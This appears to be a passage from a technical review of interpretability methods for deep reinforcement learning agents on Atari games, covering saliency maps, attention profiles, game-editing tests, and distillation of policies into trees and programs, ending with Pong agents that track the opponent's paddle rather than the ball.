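The paper's text describes the object-masking correlations as insignificant for all but one of the changes, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are weak whatever their p-values. Even the largest of these correlations, 0.27, would account for less than 8% of the variation.

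The experiment refutes the idea that the brighter something is on a saliency map, the more the agent's play depends on it, because the same map can accompany two very different effects on play. The maps were still informative about the score. They highlighted it, and changing it did make the agent play worse, which few people would have guessed from watching the game.

These changes do not settle whether the agent uses the score as a clock. An agent that looks up moves by score would fail under them, but so might one that is disrupted by digits it rarely sees, such as 3,000 at the start of a game. To distinguish these cases, someone could display a score from later in the same route. An agent using the score as a clock should then make the move that belongs to that later moment.

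### Moving the enemies closer

Enemies near the player seemed to be brighter on the Amidar maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured again. If nearby enemies are brighter, the correlations should be negative:

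| Enemy | Object masking, ordinary play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blur, ordinary play | Blur, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The researchers conclude that the impression was wrong from the start and that ordinary statistics were enough to show this. The object-masking maps fit that conclusion fairly well, but on the blur maps all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were near. This correlation mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, with enemy 1 as a possible exception (p = 0.01). Something else that varies with distance in ordinary play, perhaps the stage of the game, may therefore have produced the pattern. This is a stronger case for changing the game than the paper's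 conclusion makes, because the recordings alone would have supported the wrong explanation.

The experiment refutes the link between distance and brightness, but it did not measure whether the agent dodges enemies. Tosch and colleagues also tested that behaviour. The enemies in the original Amidar seem to follow fixed loops, so an agent can survive by learning where they will be and when. The researchers let the enemies move in other ways, such as by chasing the player on sight, and started them close to the player.

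The agent did surprisingly well at first because it used the jump button to get past the enemies. When the researchers disabled jumping, it died quickly under every type of enemy movement except the fixed loops. They conclude that agents had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies and may have memorised their paths.

Their experiment also revealed a problem with editing a game. If enemies follow a stored timetable, an enemy that has been moved jumps back to its scheduled place on the next step. An agent that ignores the moved enemy may have had almost no time to respond to it.

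Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but cannot explain it alone. They tested only one type of agent on two games, which is a narrow basis for such a general conclusion, and they call their choice of agent arbitrary. However, the burden of proof they describe does not depend on these results, because a claim about an agent's behaviour needs evidence about that behaviour even if the saliency map behind the claim is right.

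### Totalling the saliency of each object

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised 2026), Beylier, Selder and colleagues try to make saliency maps more reliable evidence, citing the survey's 7% figure as a reason for their approach. They total the saliency of each object over many frames and compare the totals between agents trained under different conditions. They also follow the totals throughout training, check them against behaviour, and repeat the measurement with other kinds of map.

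They call the totals an attention profile, although the agents have no attention mechanism. Their main maps use layer-wise relevance propagation. For each frame, they take the units in the last hidden layer that together account for 90% of the output. They then trace each unit back to the pixels and add up what falls on each object:

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

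Here $h(o)$ is the attention to object $o$, $x$ is a frame, $N$ is the number of frames, and $S$ is the set of selected units. $R_k(x)$ is unit $k$'s contribution to the output, and $R_o^{(k)}(x)$ is the part of that unit's relevance that falls on $o$.

Suppose one unit contributes 0.6 and another 0.4. If the ball receives half of the first unit's relevance and a quarter of the second's, the ball's total relevance for that frame is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. The researchers average these totals over 50 frames.

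Every agent is tested on the same 50 frames. Bricks cover more pixels than a ball, which can inflate their saliency total, but the inflation is similar for two agents given the same frames. A difference between the agents is therefore easier to trust than either percentage alone.

### Brick colours in Breakout

The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN. QR-DQN is a version of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of only the average.

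Early in training, before their scores noticeably improved, all the agents shifted attention from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle. The DQN and QR-DQN agents later shifted back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents.

If the profiles reflect what the agents rely on, changing the bricks should hurt the first two more than the others. The researchers recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in score:

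$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

An agent that drops from 400 points to 20 has a $\Delta r$ of −0.95. During training, $\Delta r$ for DQN and QR-DQN approached −1, which is close to total failure, while for A2C and PPO it stayed around 0. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels, and found no measurable effect on any agent.

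The comparison is convincing because the same colour change ruined the play of two kinds of agent and did not affect the other two. If the new colours had made the screen unrecognisable, all four should have played worse. But these agents receive grey frames, so the change tests only whether they rely on the bricks' brightness. A PPO agent could still respond to the bricks' positions even if their brightness doesn't affect it.

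The researchers also tested whether the replay buffer was the cause. DQN and QR-DQN store past moments of play in this buffer and learn from them repeatedly, while A2C and PPO learn from recent play. When the researchers trained DQN agents with buffers of 100 to 1,000,000 moments, attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones. The agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect on QR-DQN was weaker, so the buffer is probably only part of the explanation. Each curve is an average of only three agents.

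### Different algorithms, different profiles

The agents' final profiles differed by algorithm in all four games the researchers studied. They measured the distance between every pair of profiles and tested whether agents trained with the same algorithm were more alike than agents trained with different ones. The resulting statistic, $R$, is 0 if the algorithm makes no difference and 1 if it separates the profiles completely:

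| Game | $R$ |
|---|---|
| Pong | 0.80 |
| Breakout | 0.90 |
| Space Invaders | 0.88 |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.93 |

All four results have a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with the researchers' 99 random reshufflings. The researchers also say the profiles differed when performance was matched, but in Breakout the DQN agents levelled off at about 200 points while the others reached about 400.

This is a reason not to attribute a strategy to "the Breakout agent", because a description that fits a PPO agent may be wrong for a DQN that plays the same game, even if both score well. It is less clear how the profiles relate to play in the other three games, because the researchers tested the effect of changing objects only in Breakout.

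### Pong with two balls

The researchers built a version of Pong with a second ball to find out whether attention follows reward. The first ball was always scored as usual, so the agent gained a point for getting it past the opponent and was penalized for missing it. In one variant, the second ball was worth nothing. In another, the agent gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed.

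They trained 50 agents on each variant. When the second ball gave no reward, the agents attended mostly to the first ball but also somewhat to the second. When both balls gave rewards, the agents attended mostly to the second, probably because it gave a reward at every hit. The two groups' profiles were almost completely separate ($R$ = 0.97).

The researchers then gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball they attended to more. Agents trained with a worthless second ball still paid it some attention and, consistent with that, sometimes chased it. New agents trained with the ball colours swapped had the same attention pattern, so the colours do not explain it.

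The profile thus predicted a choice that the researchers had not used to build the profile, which most saliency maps have not done. The result is weaker evidence that attention to a ball causes the agent to choose it. Rewarding hits on the second ball trains an agent both to respond to that ball and to pursue it, so the response and the pursuit would increase together even if neither caused the other. The test also shows which ball an agent prefers, but not how the agent works out where to meet it.

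### What an attention profile leaves out

The method needs someone to label the objects first. For the Atari games, the researchers took the positions of moving objects from the console's memory and marked fixed objects by hand. The method would give a misleading profile of an agent that relies on something unlabeled, such as the corridors in Ms. Pacman. Relations between objects, such as the distance from the ball to the paddle, are also hard to label, although many strategies depend on them.

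The choice of frames also matters, because every labelled object must be visible and none may overlap, which may exclude some moments when objects meet. Averaging over 50 frames then removes the order of events. For A2C and PPO, the measured layer feeds both the policy and the value estimate, so the profile does not separate effects on the next move from effects on the predicted reward.

Repeating the analysis with gradient, smoothed-gradient and blur maps reproduced some of the findings. DQN and QR-DQN favoured the bricks with every kind of map, and attention shifted in a similar order during training. However, the percentages differed between maps. Smoothed gradients gave the bricks a larger share for PPO and A2C than the other maps did, and in the custom Pong game the three alternatives placed over 60% of the saliency on the background. A figure such as "60% of its attention is on the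 bricks" should therefore be reported with the type of map used.

For Space Invaders, the researchers labelled the player, the shields, the shots, the score and the aliens, treating all the aliens as one object. This labelling can show that an agent responds to aliens, but not whether it singles out a particular alien.

### Does the Space Invaders agent aim at single aliens?

Greydanus and colleagues inferred from their saliency maps that their agent aims at individual aliens. Atrey and colleagues list this claim as untested and did not test it themselves. At least three other strategies could produce a similar map: targeting dense groups, firing at whatever is overhead, or following a routine of positions. The last is a serious possibility, because when Tosch and colleagues removed shields from their version of Space Invaders, the agent kept to its preferred positions.

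Removing aliens would separate these explanations. Suppose an alien lights up on the policy map while the cannon is still some distance away, and it is the last alien in its column:

| Change | Aims at one alien | Goes for dense groups | Fires at whatever is overhead | Follows a routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the bright alien | Turns towards another alien | Keeps heading for the group | Keeps its course but does not fire in the empty column | Keeps its course and fires anyway |
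| Remove the aliens around it | Still goes for the bright alien | Turns towards another group | Keeps its course and shoots the bright alien | Keeps its course |
| Remove a dark alien equally far away | Little change | Little change | Little change | No change |

*HackAtari* (2024) can make such changes by editing the memory of the original games while they run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it to test agents on simplified games that people play just as well as the originals. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 games in *JAXtari* so that a researcher can change an object after any step with a few lines of code. Their ready-made changes for Space Invaders move or remove the shields but not individual aliens, so this test would need a new change. They warn that agents do not transfer directly between separately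 written versions of a game, so an agent trained on the original should be tested in that version.

The whole test could run as follows:

1. Write the claim in the standard form: one alien is salient, so the agent has learned to select it as a target, and it therefore moves into line with that alien and fires. Write down the rival explanations and what each predicts before running anything.

2. Turn the words into measurements. Label every alien separately, and define the target as the brightest one on the policy map 15 decisions (one second) before a shot. Record whether the cannon reaches the target's column and whether it fires there, allowing for the aliens' movement while the shot is in the air.

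3. Start with checks that need no editing. Run the agent with sticky actions to see whether it is replaying memorised button presses. Then count how often it shoots the target and how often it shoots another alien equally close to the cannon. If the two numbers are similar over several hundred shots, the claim is already in trouble.

4. Save about 200 suitable moments and make four copies of each: one unchanged and one for each row of the table. Remove the aliens from the game state instead of painting over them. Aliens disappear in normal play too, so the agent will see a screen the game could really produce. An alien pushed out of its row would look unfamiliar, and the agent might react to that.

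5. Let the agent's memory catch up. If it receives four stacked frames, the removed alien remains in its input until four new frames have arrived. An agent with an LSTM may remember it for longer, so make the change earlier as well and compare. Edit each copy only once, because Atrey and colleagues caution that repeated changes work poorly on agents with memory.

6. Compare the copies by where the cannon goes and when it fires. Say it reaches the target's column in 150 of the 200 unchanged copies, in 60 after the target disappears, and in 146 after a dark alien disappears. That would be strong evidence that the target guides its movement. If it still reaches the column in 148 copies without the target, the alien was not guiding it, however bright it looked. The game score is a poor substitute for these counts, since Tosch and colleagues found that even random play scored fairly well in their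 version, and a change can also make the game harder.

7. Repeat the test with a second kind of map, with agents from other training runs and algorithms, and with versions saved during training. In half-trained agents, which Greydanus and colleagues thought fired without aiming, removing the brightest alien should have little effect on the cannon's course.

8. State only what the test supports. A positive result would justify "when an alien is alone in its column, this agent usually moves towards the one that is brightest on its policy map, and changes course if that alien disappears". To claim that it also aims at aliens in a full formation, repeat the test there.

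## Rewriting the policy as rules, trees or programs

Even a well-tested claim about a saliency map covers only part of an agent's behaviour. A more ambitious approach rewrites the whole policy as rules, each with a condition and an action, such as "if the ball is more than 4 pixels above the paddle, move up". Unlike a saliency map, this rule lets a reader who knows where the ball and paddle are work out the next move by hand, and how that move would change if the ball were lower.

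One way to get readable rules is distillation, which trains a simple model to imitate a network that already plays well. The rules may describe that network wrongly. The other way is to train a readable policy from the start. Those rules are the agent itself, so they can't misdescribe it, but they don't explain any other agent.

### VIPER: from a network to a tree

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which every path ends in an action. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, an algorithm that distils a trained network into such a tree. They wanted trees mainly because software can prove properties of their behaviour, but people can also follow them by hand.

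A tree that tested single pixels would be unreadable, so for Pong the researchers gave the tree a short list of numbers: the position and velocity of the ball, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the agent's paddle. The paper gives the number of inputs as seven but lists eight. The network, a DQN that averaged a perfect 21 points, still played from screen images.

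VIPER works in rounds:

1. Collect states. The network plays ten games in the first round, and the newest tree plays them in every later round.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from this collection, picking a state more often if a mistake there could cost more.
5. Fit a new tree with CART, a standard algorithm that keeps adding the question that best separates the actions.
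6. Repeat, for 80 rounds in Pong, and keep the tree that performs best.

The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to situations that the network never gets into. A tree trained only on the network's games would have no examples of what to do once its paddle is far too low. This part of the procedure comes from an older method called DAgger. VIPER adds the weighting in step 4, where the weight of state $s$ is

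$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the network's forecast of the return after action $a$, and $V(s)$ is its forecast if it acts as usual. Two invented moments in Pong show the effect:

| Moment | Forecast for up | Forecast for stay | Forecast for down | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball is moving away | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| The ball is about to reach the paddle | 0.70 | −0.40 | −0.50 | 1.20 |

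The training set will contain the second moment about 60 times as often as the first, so a mistake there will count much more when CART fits the tree. The weight is always based on the worst possible mistake, the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts. If the forecasts were 0.70, 0.69 and −0.50, the weight would still be 1.20, although staying instead of moving up would lower the forecast by only 0.01. For networks that output action probabilities instead of forecasts, VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities.

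Bastani and colleagues report the smallest tree that reached a given score in Pong:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with 769 nodes has 384 questions and 385 leaves. The researchers limited the depth to at most 16 questions, so a person could trace any single decision, but reading the whole tree would be tedious. Someone who wants the gist might do better with the 127-node tree, which scores 20, only one point less.

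It is less clear how much of the reduction in size comes from the weighting. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) compared weighted and unweighted trees of the same size on the standard version of Pong and found that both kinds scored about the same on average. They suggest several possible reasons, including that their trees could test more complicated conditions. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible for their score.

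A bigger problem in explaining the network is that the tree's inputs leave out the opponent's paddle. If the DQN relied on that paddle, the tree would have had to reproduce the DQN's moves using the ball, and might still have scored 21. The tree plays Pong well, but its use of the ball doesn't prove that the network used it too.

In a simplified Pong with no opponent, where the paddle only has to keep the ball from reaching the bottom, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. The tree was small enough for the researchers to check every allowed starting position with a theorem prover, which found one where the paddle swings back and forth and can miss a ball near the edge. They added one condition to the top of the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses. The original network did not have this flaw, so the tree differed from it in a way that the 50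 games had not revealed.

VIPER also needs a network that can label new states throughout the process, so it can't work from recordings of an agent's play alone. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) extract a simple linear policy from stored experience, giving more weight to states where one action is clearly better. They tested the method on classic control problems and financial trading.

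### SCoBots: objects, then relations

"The ball is above the paddle" compares two positions, but each test in an ordinary decision tree uses only one number. Suppose the ball and the paddle can each be at ten heights. A tree that tests one height at a time needs at least 18 tests in total to cover every combination. With the difference between the heights as an input, one test is enough.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built this idea into agents called SCoBots, which choose an action in three stages:

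1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, current and previous position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector chooses the move from these numbers. During training it is a small network with two layers of 64 units, which VIPER then distils into a tree.

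In one frame of Skiing, the tree selected the action "right" because the signed horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. In Pong, the same kind of inspection showed that the agent followed the opponent's paddle.

People can also guide a SCoBot by deleting inputs they consider irrelevant or by adding rewards based on the relations. In Kangaroo, the researchers rewarded progress towards the captive baby because the game gives more points for punching monkeys. The table compares the SCoBots' average scores with those of ordinary PPO agents that played from pixels. All agents trained for 20 million frames, with three runs each.

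| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Pixel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

The paper says that SCoBots do at least as well as the pixel agents in all nine games, but the guided version is clearly behind in Boxing. The unguided version is the fairer comparison, since some guided agents received extra rewards. It is ahead of the pixel agents in seven games, though only slightly in Pong and Bowling.

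The pixel agents were not especially strong, however. In an older version of the games without sticky actions, the same kind of agent scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. SCoBots also had an advantage because they received the objects as input, while the pixel agents had to learn to interpret the images. The results show that a short list of relations contains enough information to play these games reasonably well.

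When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six games, while the small networks did noticeably worse only in Seaquest. A tree has to approximate the difference between two positions with many yes-or-no tests, whereas a network can compute it internally.

All of this depends on the object extractor. The researchers used OCAtari, a tool that reads object positions from the console's memory and makes almost no mistakes. To imitate a worse extractor, they hid each object 5% of the time and shifted positions randomly, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Only Kangaroo scores dropped noticeably, but this test used the small networks, and a tree with a sharp threshold at 15 pixels could be more sensitive to a 3-pixel error.

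The extractor also limits what the agent can use, as with object-centric masking. In Ms. Pacman, the extractor's list leaves out the maze walls, so no rule can refer to them.

### A readable and an unreadable Pong policy

INTERPRETER, the method of Kohler and colleagues, distils a network into a short Python program. It fits trees in much the same way as VIPER, but its trees can also test the difference between any two inputs. Seaquest has 172 inputs, which would give 14,706 pairs, so the method first drops inputs that never change, such as the positions of fixed objects. This leaves 54 inputs and 1,431 pairs. After fitting the trees, INTERPRETER rewrites the best one as nested "if" statements.

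A minimal Pong policy in this form might look like the following invented example, in which heights are in pixels from the top of the screen:

```
if ball.y - paddle.y < -4:
    return "UP"
elif ball.y - paddle.y > 4:
    return "DOWN"
else:
    return "STAY"
```

If the ball is at 60 and the paddle is at 80, the ball's position minus the paddle's is −20, so the paddle moves up. The program meets all the requirements for a stated strategy if it matches the agent. The simple Pong program that INTERPRETER extracted is longer, with six tests, including one on the opponent's paddle.

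Programs with at most 64 nodes matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games, and 16 nodes were enough in Pong, Asterix and Space Invaders. Without the differences, no tree came close to its network at the sizes tested. Tennis was too hard for a single 64-node program, but two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, did better.

A person can also edit such a program. The Seaquest agent rarely brought divers to the surface because the game gives no points for picking them up. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program to make the submarine rise once it has a diver on board. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of games, up from 18.6%. Changing a network's behaviour this precisely would normally require retraining.

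*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces INSIGHT, which expresses the policy as equations instead. Existing image models first find and track the objects in 10,000 frames, and a smaller network learns to predict their coordinates. Another network then learns to play, while a set of equations is fitted to imitate it using only the coordinates. The equations may contain squares, cubes, products and sums, and a penalty pushes most of their coefficients to zero.

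This invented equation for the logit of "up" has the same general form, with heights running from 0 at the top of the screen to 1 at the bottom:

$$z_{\text{up}} = 2\,(y_{\text{ball}} - y_{\text{paddle}} + 0.1)^2 - 0.5\, y_{\text{paddle}}\, y_{\text{opponent}}$$

The logit is easy to compute, but it is hard to see what the agent does. If the opponent is at 0.4 and the agent's paddle rises from 0.5 to 0.4 (smaller values are higher on the screen), the logit for "up" increases from −0.02 to 0.10 when the ball is low, at 0.6, but falls from 0.08 to 0 when the ball is high, at 0.1. The action also depends on the logits for "down" and "stay", which have their own equations. INSIGHT's inputs include coordinates from four successive frames, so a real policy can have many more terms.

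INSIGHT's equations averaged 20.9 in Pong, compared with 20.4 for an ordinary network of the same design, and had the higher average in seven of nine games. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between INSIGHT's three training runs.

To make the equations readable, Luo and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to explain them in words. Given only the equations, it answered that the policy was complex and non-linear, which is true but unhelpful. They got better answers by taking it through the equations step by step. It correctly identified the influence of the opponent's paddle, but it also concluded that "up" becomes less likely when the agent's paddle moves up. The researchers point out that the effect on one of the terms is hard to determine. GPT-4 also got the paddle's direction of movement wrong when explaining a single decision.

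The researchers did not measure how accurate the explanations were overall. Kohler and colleagues suspect that such explanations reflect a language model's prior knowledge of Pong more than its understanding of the polynomials. One could test this by giving the model equations for an agent that avoids the ball and checking whether its explanation still describes ordinary play.

Even the names in the equations may be misleading. INSIGHT keeps adjusting its coordinate predictions while it learns to play. This reduced the average error for the objects the policy uses from 3.1% to 1.3% of the screen in Pong, but increased it from 2.5% to 5.4% in Breakout. A variable called "ball" might therefore give a position somewhat away from the ball, and a reader could not tell this from the game score.

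Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods. INTERPRETER's program got the highest ratings for showing which inputs matter, how the policy uses them and whether it acts for the right reasons. This fits the two examples above, but the participants were specialists, and a rating is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of the agent's next move. Towers and colleagues found that people's confidence in their understanding predicted their accuracy poorly.

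### Size, score and fidelity

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* uses the same two measures to compare how hard trees and equations are to read. The time a computer needs to choose one action stands for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it. Counting nodes or weights is not enough, because a person following one decision reads only a single path through a tree but has to work through an entire equation.

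The researchers first wrote every policy as plain arithmetic and "if" statements, without shortcuts such as matrix operations. When they skipped this step, policies of the same type got almost the same result regardless of size.

One study distilled existing networks into about 40,000 small policies, about 400 of them for Atari games with object lists as input. The policies were linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees that test differences between inputs, and small networks. Trees tended to score best in the Atari games, while small networks did better on simple control tasks, and no type had the best balance of score and readability on every task. Even with the best imitation method, the average Atari policy scored below the network it imitated. This result is less encouraging than INTERPRETER's, but the average includes policy types that suit these games poorly.

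Time and bytes cannot measure whether the words in a program mean anything to a reader. A test of "ball.y" costs about as much as a test of "x17". They also don't measure fidelity, and neither does the score. A simple measure of fidelity is the share of $N$ test states in which the rules and the network choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{rules}(s_i) = \text{network}(s_i)\right]$$

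The bracket counts as 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which fidelity is a very poor predictor of score. An agent stands in a long corridor. The best policy is to walk left and step down just before the end, where there is a large reward. "Always go left" differs from this policy in only one state, but it misses the reward and earns nothing. The agent would do much better with "always go right", which differs from the best policy almost everywhere but leads to a reward nearly as large at the other end.

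The VIPER paper uses the example to justify weighting states by how much reward a mistake would lose. This is right for copying an agent's performance, but it can mislead when the aim is to explain the agent's strategy. In the example, "always go right" would score highly but be almost entirely wrong as a description of what the agent does. VIPER deliberately lets the tree disagree with the agent where this has little effect on reward. The Pong agent that Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata observed retreated to the lower right corner after each shot. If the retreat hardly affected the agent's forecasts of future reward, a tree could leave it out and still score 21.

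An extracted program can match a policy's every action in ordinary use and still mislead a reader about what the policy depends on. Kohler and colleagues ran INTERPRETER on a hand-written policy for fertilising maize in a simulator, one of the few cases where the true rule is known. The policy applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The extracted program chose the same amount as the policy every time, so its fidelity was 100%. But its tests are of the form "nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5", and none of them contains a date from the original rule. If somebody changed the nitrogen level without changing the date, the program might act differently from the policy.

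The same problem arises whenever two things always move together on the screen, so a distilled policy needs the same tests as an interpretation of a saliency map. Someone who distils a pixel agent should list every object, even those that seem irrelevant, and report how often the rules agree with the network on new games, alongside the score. They should then change the game and check that the rules and the network still act alike.

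### Learning a readable policy from the start

SCoBots and INSIGHT combine learning a policy with extracting one. Both train a new network and then write rules for it, so their rules are little help in understanding a pixel agent that has already been trained. Other methods don't need a separate network to imitate.

Programs are hard to train because training usually works by making many tiny adjustments, while a program either contains an "if" statement or doesn't. One solution is to train a mixture of many possible programs, each with a probability, and keep the most likely one at the end. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) show that when an earlier method did this in a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the score collapsed because it had depended partly on the discarded programs. Further training never restored it.

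DiPRL avoids the sudden cut by making the mixture settle on one program during training. It penalises the entropy $H$ of the mixture, which is 0 when one program has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. If $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely program, then

$$1 - p_{\max} \le 1 - e^{-H}$$

The final choice can discard up to 63% of the mixture when the entropy is 1, but at most 9.5% when it is 0.1.

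For CartPole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, DiPRL found a program with a single condition:

$$\text{go left if } -0.16 - 0.31 f_0 - 2.1 f_1 - 6.6 f_2 - 2.3 f_3 > 0, \text{ otherwise go right}$$

The inputs $f_0$ to $f_3$ are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. If the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and everything else is zero, the sum is −0.16 − 0.33 = −0.49, so the cart moves right to get back under the pole. The program earns the maximum score of 500. It chooses the actions itself, so there is no separate policy it could misrepresent. CartPole is an easy case because it has only four inputs, each with a clear meaning. An Atari agent would again need an object extractor, and a weighted sum of 50 coordinates would be much harder to interpret.

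*MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the rules. The model keeps a plain-English rulebook of how the game works, based on what it observes in play, and turns it into a program that predicts what will happen next. When a prediction fails, the model revises the rulebook, the program or both. The model's weights never change.

In Pong, the rule for how the ball bounces off a paddle had three published versions. The first divided the paddle into four bands, each sending the ball off at a different angle, and did not allow a horizontal return, but a ball that hit the centre later came back horizontally. The second replaced the bands with a formula based on the distance from the centre, but further hits showed that it overestimated the vertical speed. The third returned to bands, but of unequal size, with a maximum vertical speed of 2 pixels per frame.

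A separate controller uses the program to predict the results of possible actions and picks the next one, without consulting the language model again. It won all three test games 21–0:

| Player | Score in Pong | Frames used for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Memento 3 | 21 | 9,504 |
| EfficientZero V2, which learns a neural model of the game | 20.8 | 400,000 |
| Rainbow | 20.9 | 200 million |
| The same language model choosing each action directly | −19 | 0 |

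At normal speed, 9,504 frames are less than three minutes of play. The count almost certainly leaves out the games that Zhao and colleagues used to decide when to stop, because learning ended only after a 21–0 win, and even the shortest of the three test games lasted about 13,400 frames. Unlike the neural networks, the language model also started with general knowledge of balls, paddles and probably Pong itself. The result is still impressive, and the same model failed without a rulebook, which suggests that its prior knowledge was not enough.

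The rulebook is the most readable output of any method here, but it describes the game rather than the player's strategy. A reader can use it to predict where the ball will go after hitting the edge of a paddle, but to predict which edge the controller will use, they have to run the program and compare the possible shots, as the controller does. The program also has some errors in how the paddles move, which the controller corrects for by re-estimating the situation from recent frames before each move. Getting a short rule such as "aim high when the opponent is low" would take another step, for example using VIPER to distil the controller into a tree.

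## Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

SCoBots, which choose moves using a list of objects and relations, led researchers to discover that ordinary Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle, a flaw that saliency maps had not revealed. The pixel agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained with PPO averaged 20.9 points out of a possible 21 without sticky actions, and 16.4 with them. Importance maps, a kind of saliency map, marked the ball and both paddles as relevant, and DQNs gave similar maps. A person would watch the same three objects, so it was natural to assume that the agents track the ball, move to meet it and aim past the opponent.

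### What the tree showed

Delfosse and colleagues traced a SCoBot's decision in one Pong frame and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and only slightly on the ball.

Following the opponent's paddle can work because the computer moves that paddle up or down toward the ball, with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every tenth frame. The correlation was 99.6%.

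With a correlation this high, recordings of ordinary play are a poor way to find out which of the two objects an agent follows. Suppose someone fits a linear formula that predicts the agent's movements from both heights. A correlation of $r$ multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.996^2} \approx 125$$

They would need about 125 times as many independent observations as they would if the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were unrelated. The correlation may be lower when a strong agent plays, because it wins points by sending the ball where the opponent's paddle can't reach it. But the agent has to position its paddle while the ball is approaching, when the opponent is usually still following the ball.

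The researchers suggest that agents prefer the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen. This explanation makes sense for agents that play from pixels, but it is less convincing for SCoBots, which get object positions from the console's memory.

### Hiding and freezing the opponent

To test the tree's explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The ball still behaved normally, so an agent that tracked only the ball should have played as well as before. Instead, both the pixel agents and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play, a score of about −20.7.

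In a second test, the opponent's paddle stays still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits the ball back. *HackAtari* explains that Pong stores the paddle's vertical position in two memory cells but ignores changes to one of them, so the researchers overwrote the other. Their PPO agents' score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. PPO agents trained against the frozen opponent from the start averaged 18.1, so freezing it does not make the game harder to learn.

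*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* repeats the test with more kinds of agent, most of them trained for 200 million frames:

| Agent | Normal Pong | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN, a variant of DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN, another variant | 19 | −18 |
| C51, a DQN that predicts a range of returns | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA, which learns from many parallel games | 9 | 6 |

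An agent that scores −15 still wins about six points while losing 21, but this does not prove that it was partly tracking the ball. A frozen opponent stays where it last hit the ball, so a ball that travels straight across arrives at the opponent's height, and an agent that only matched that height would return it.

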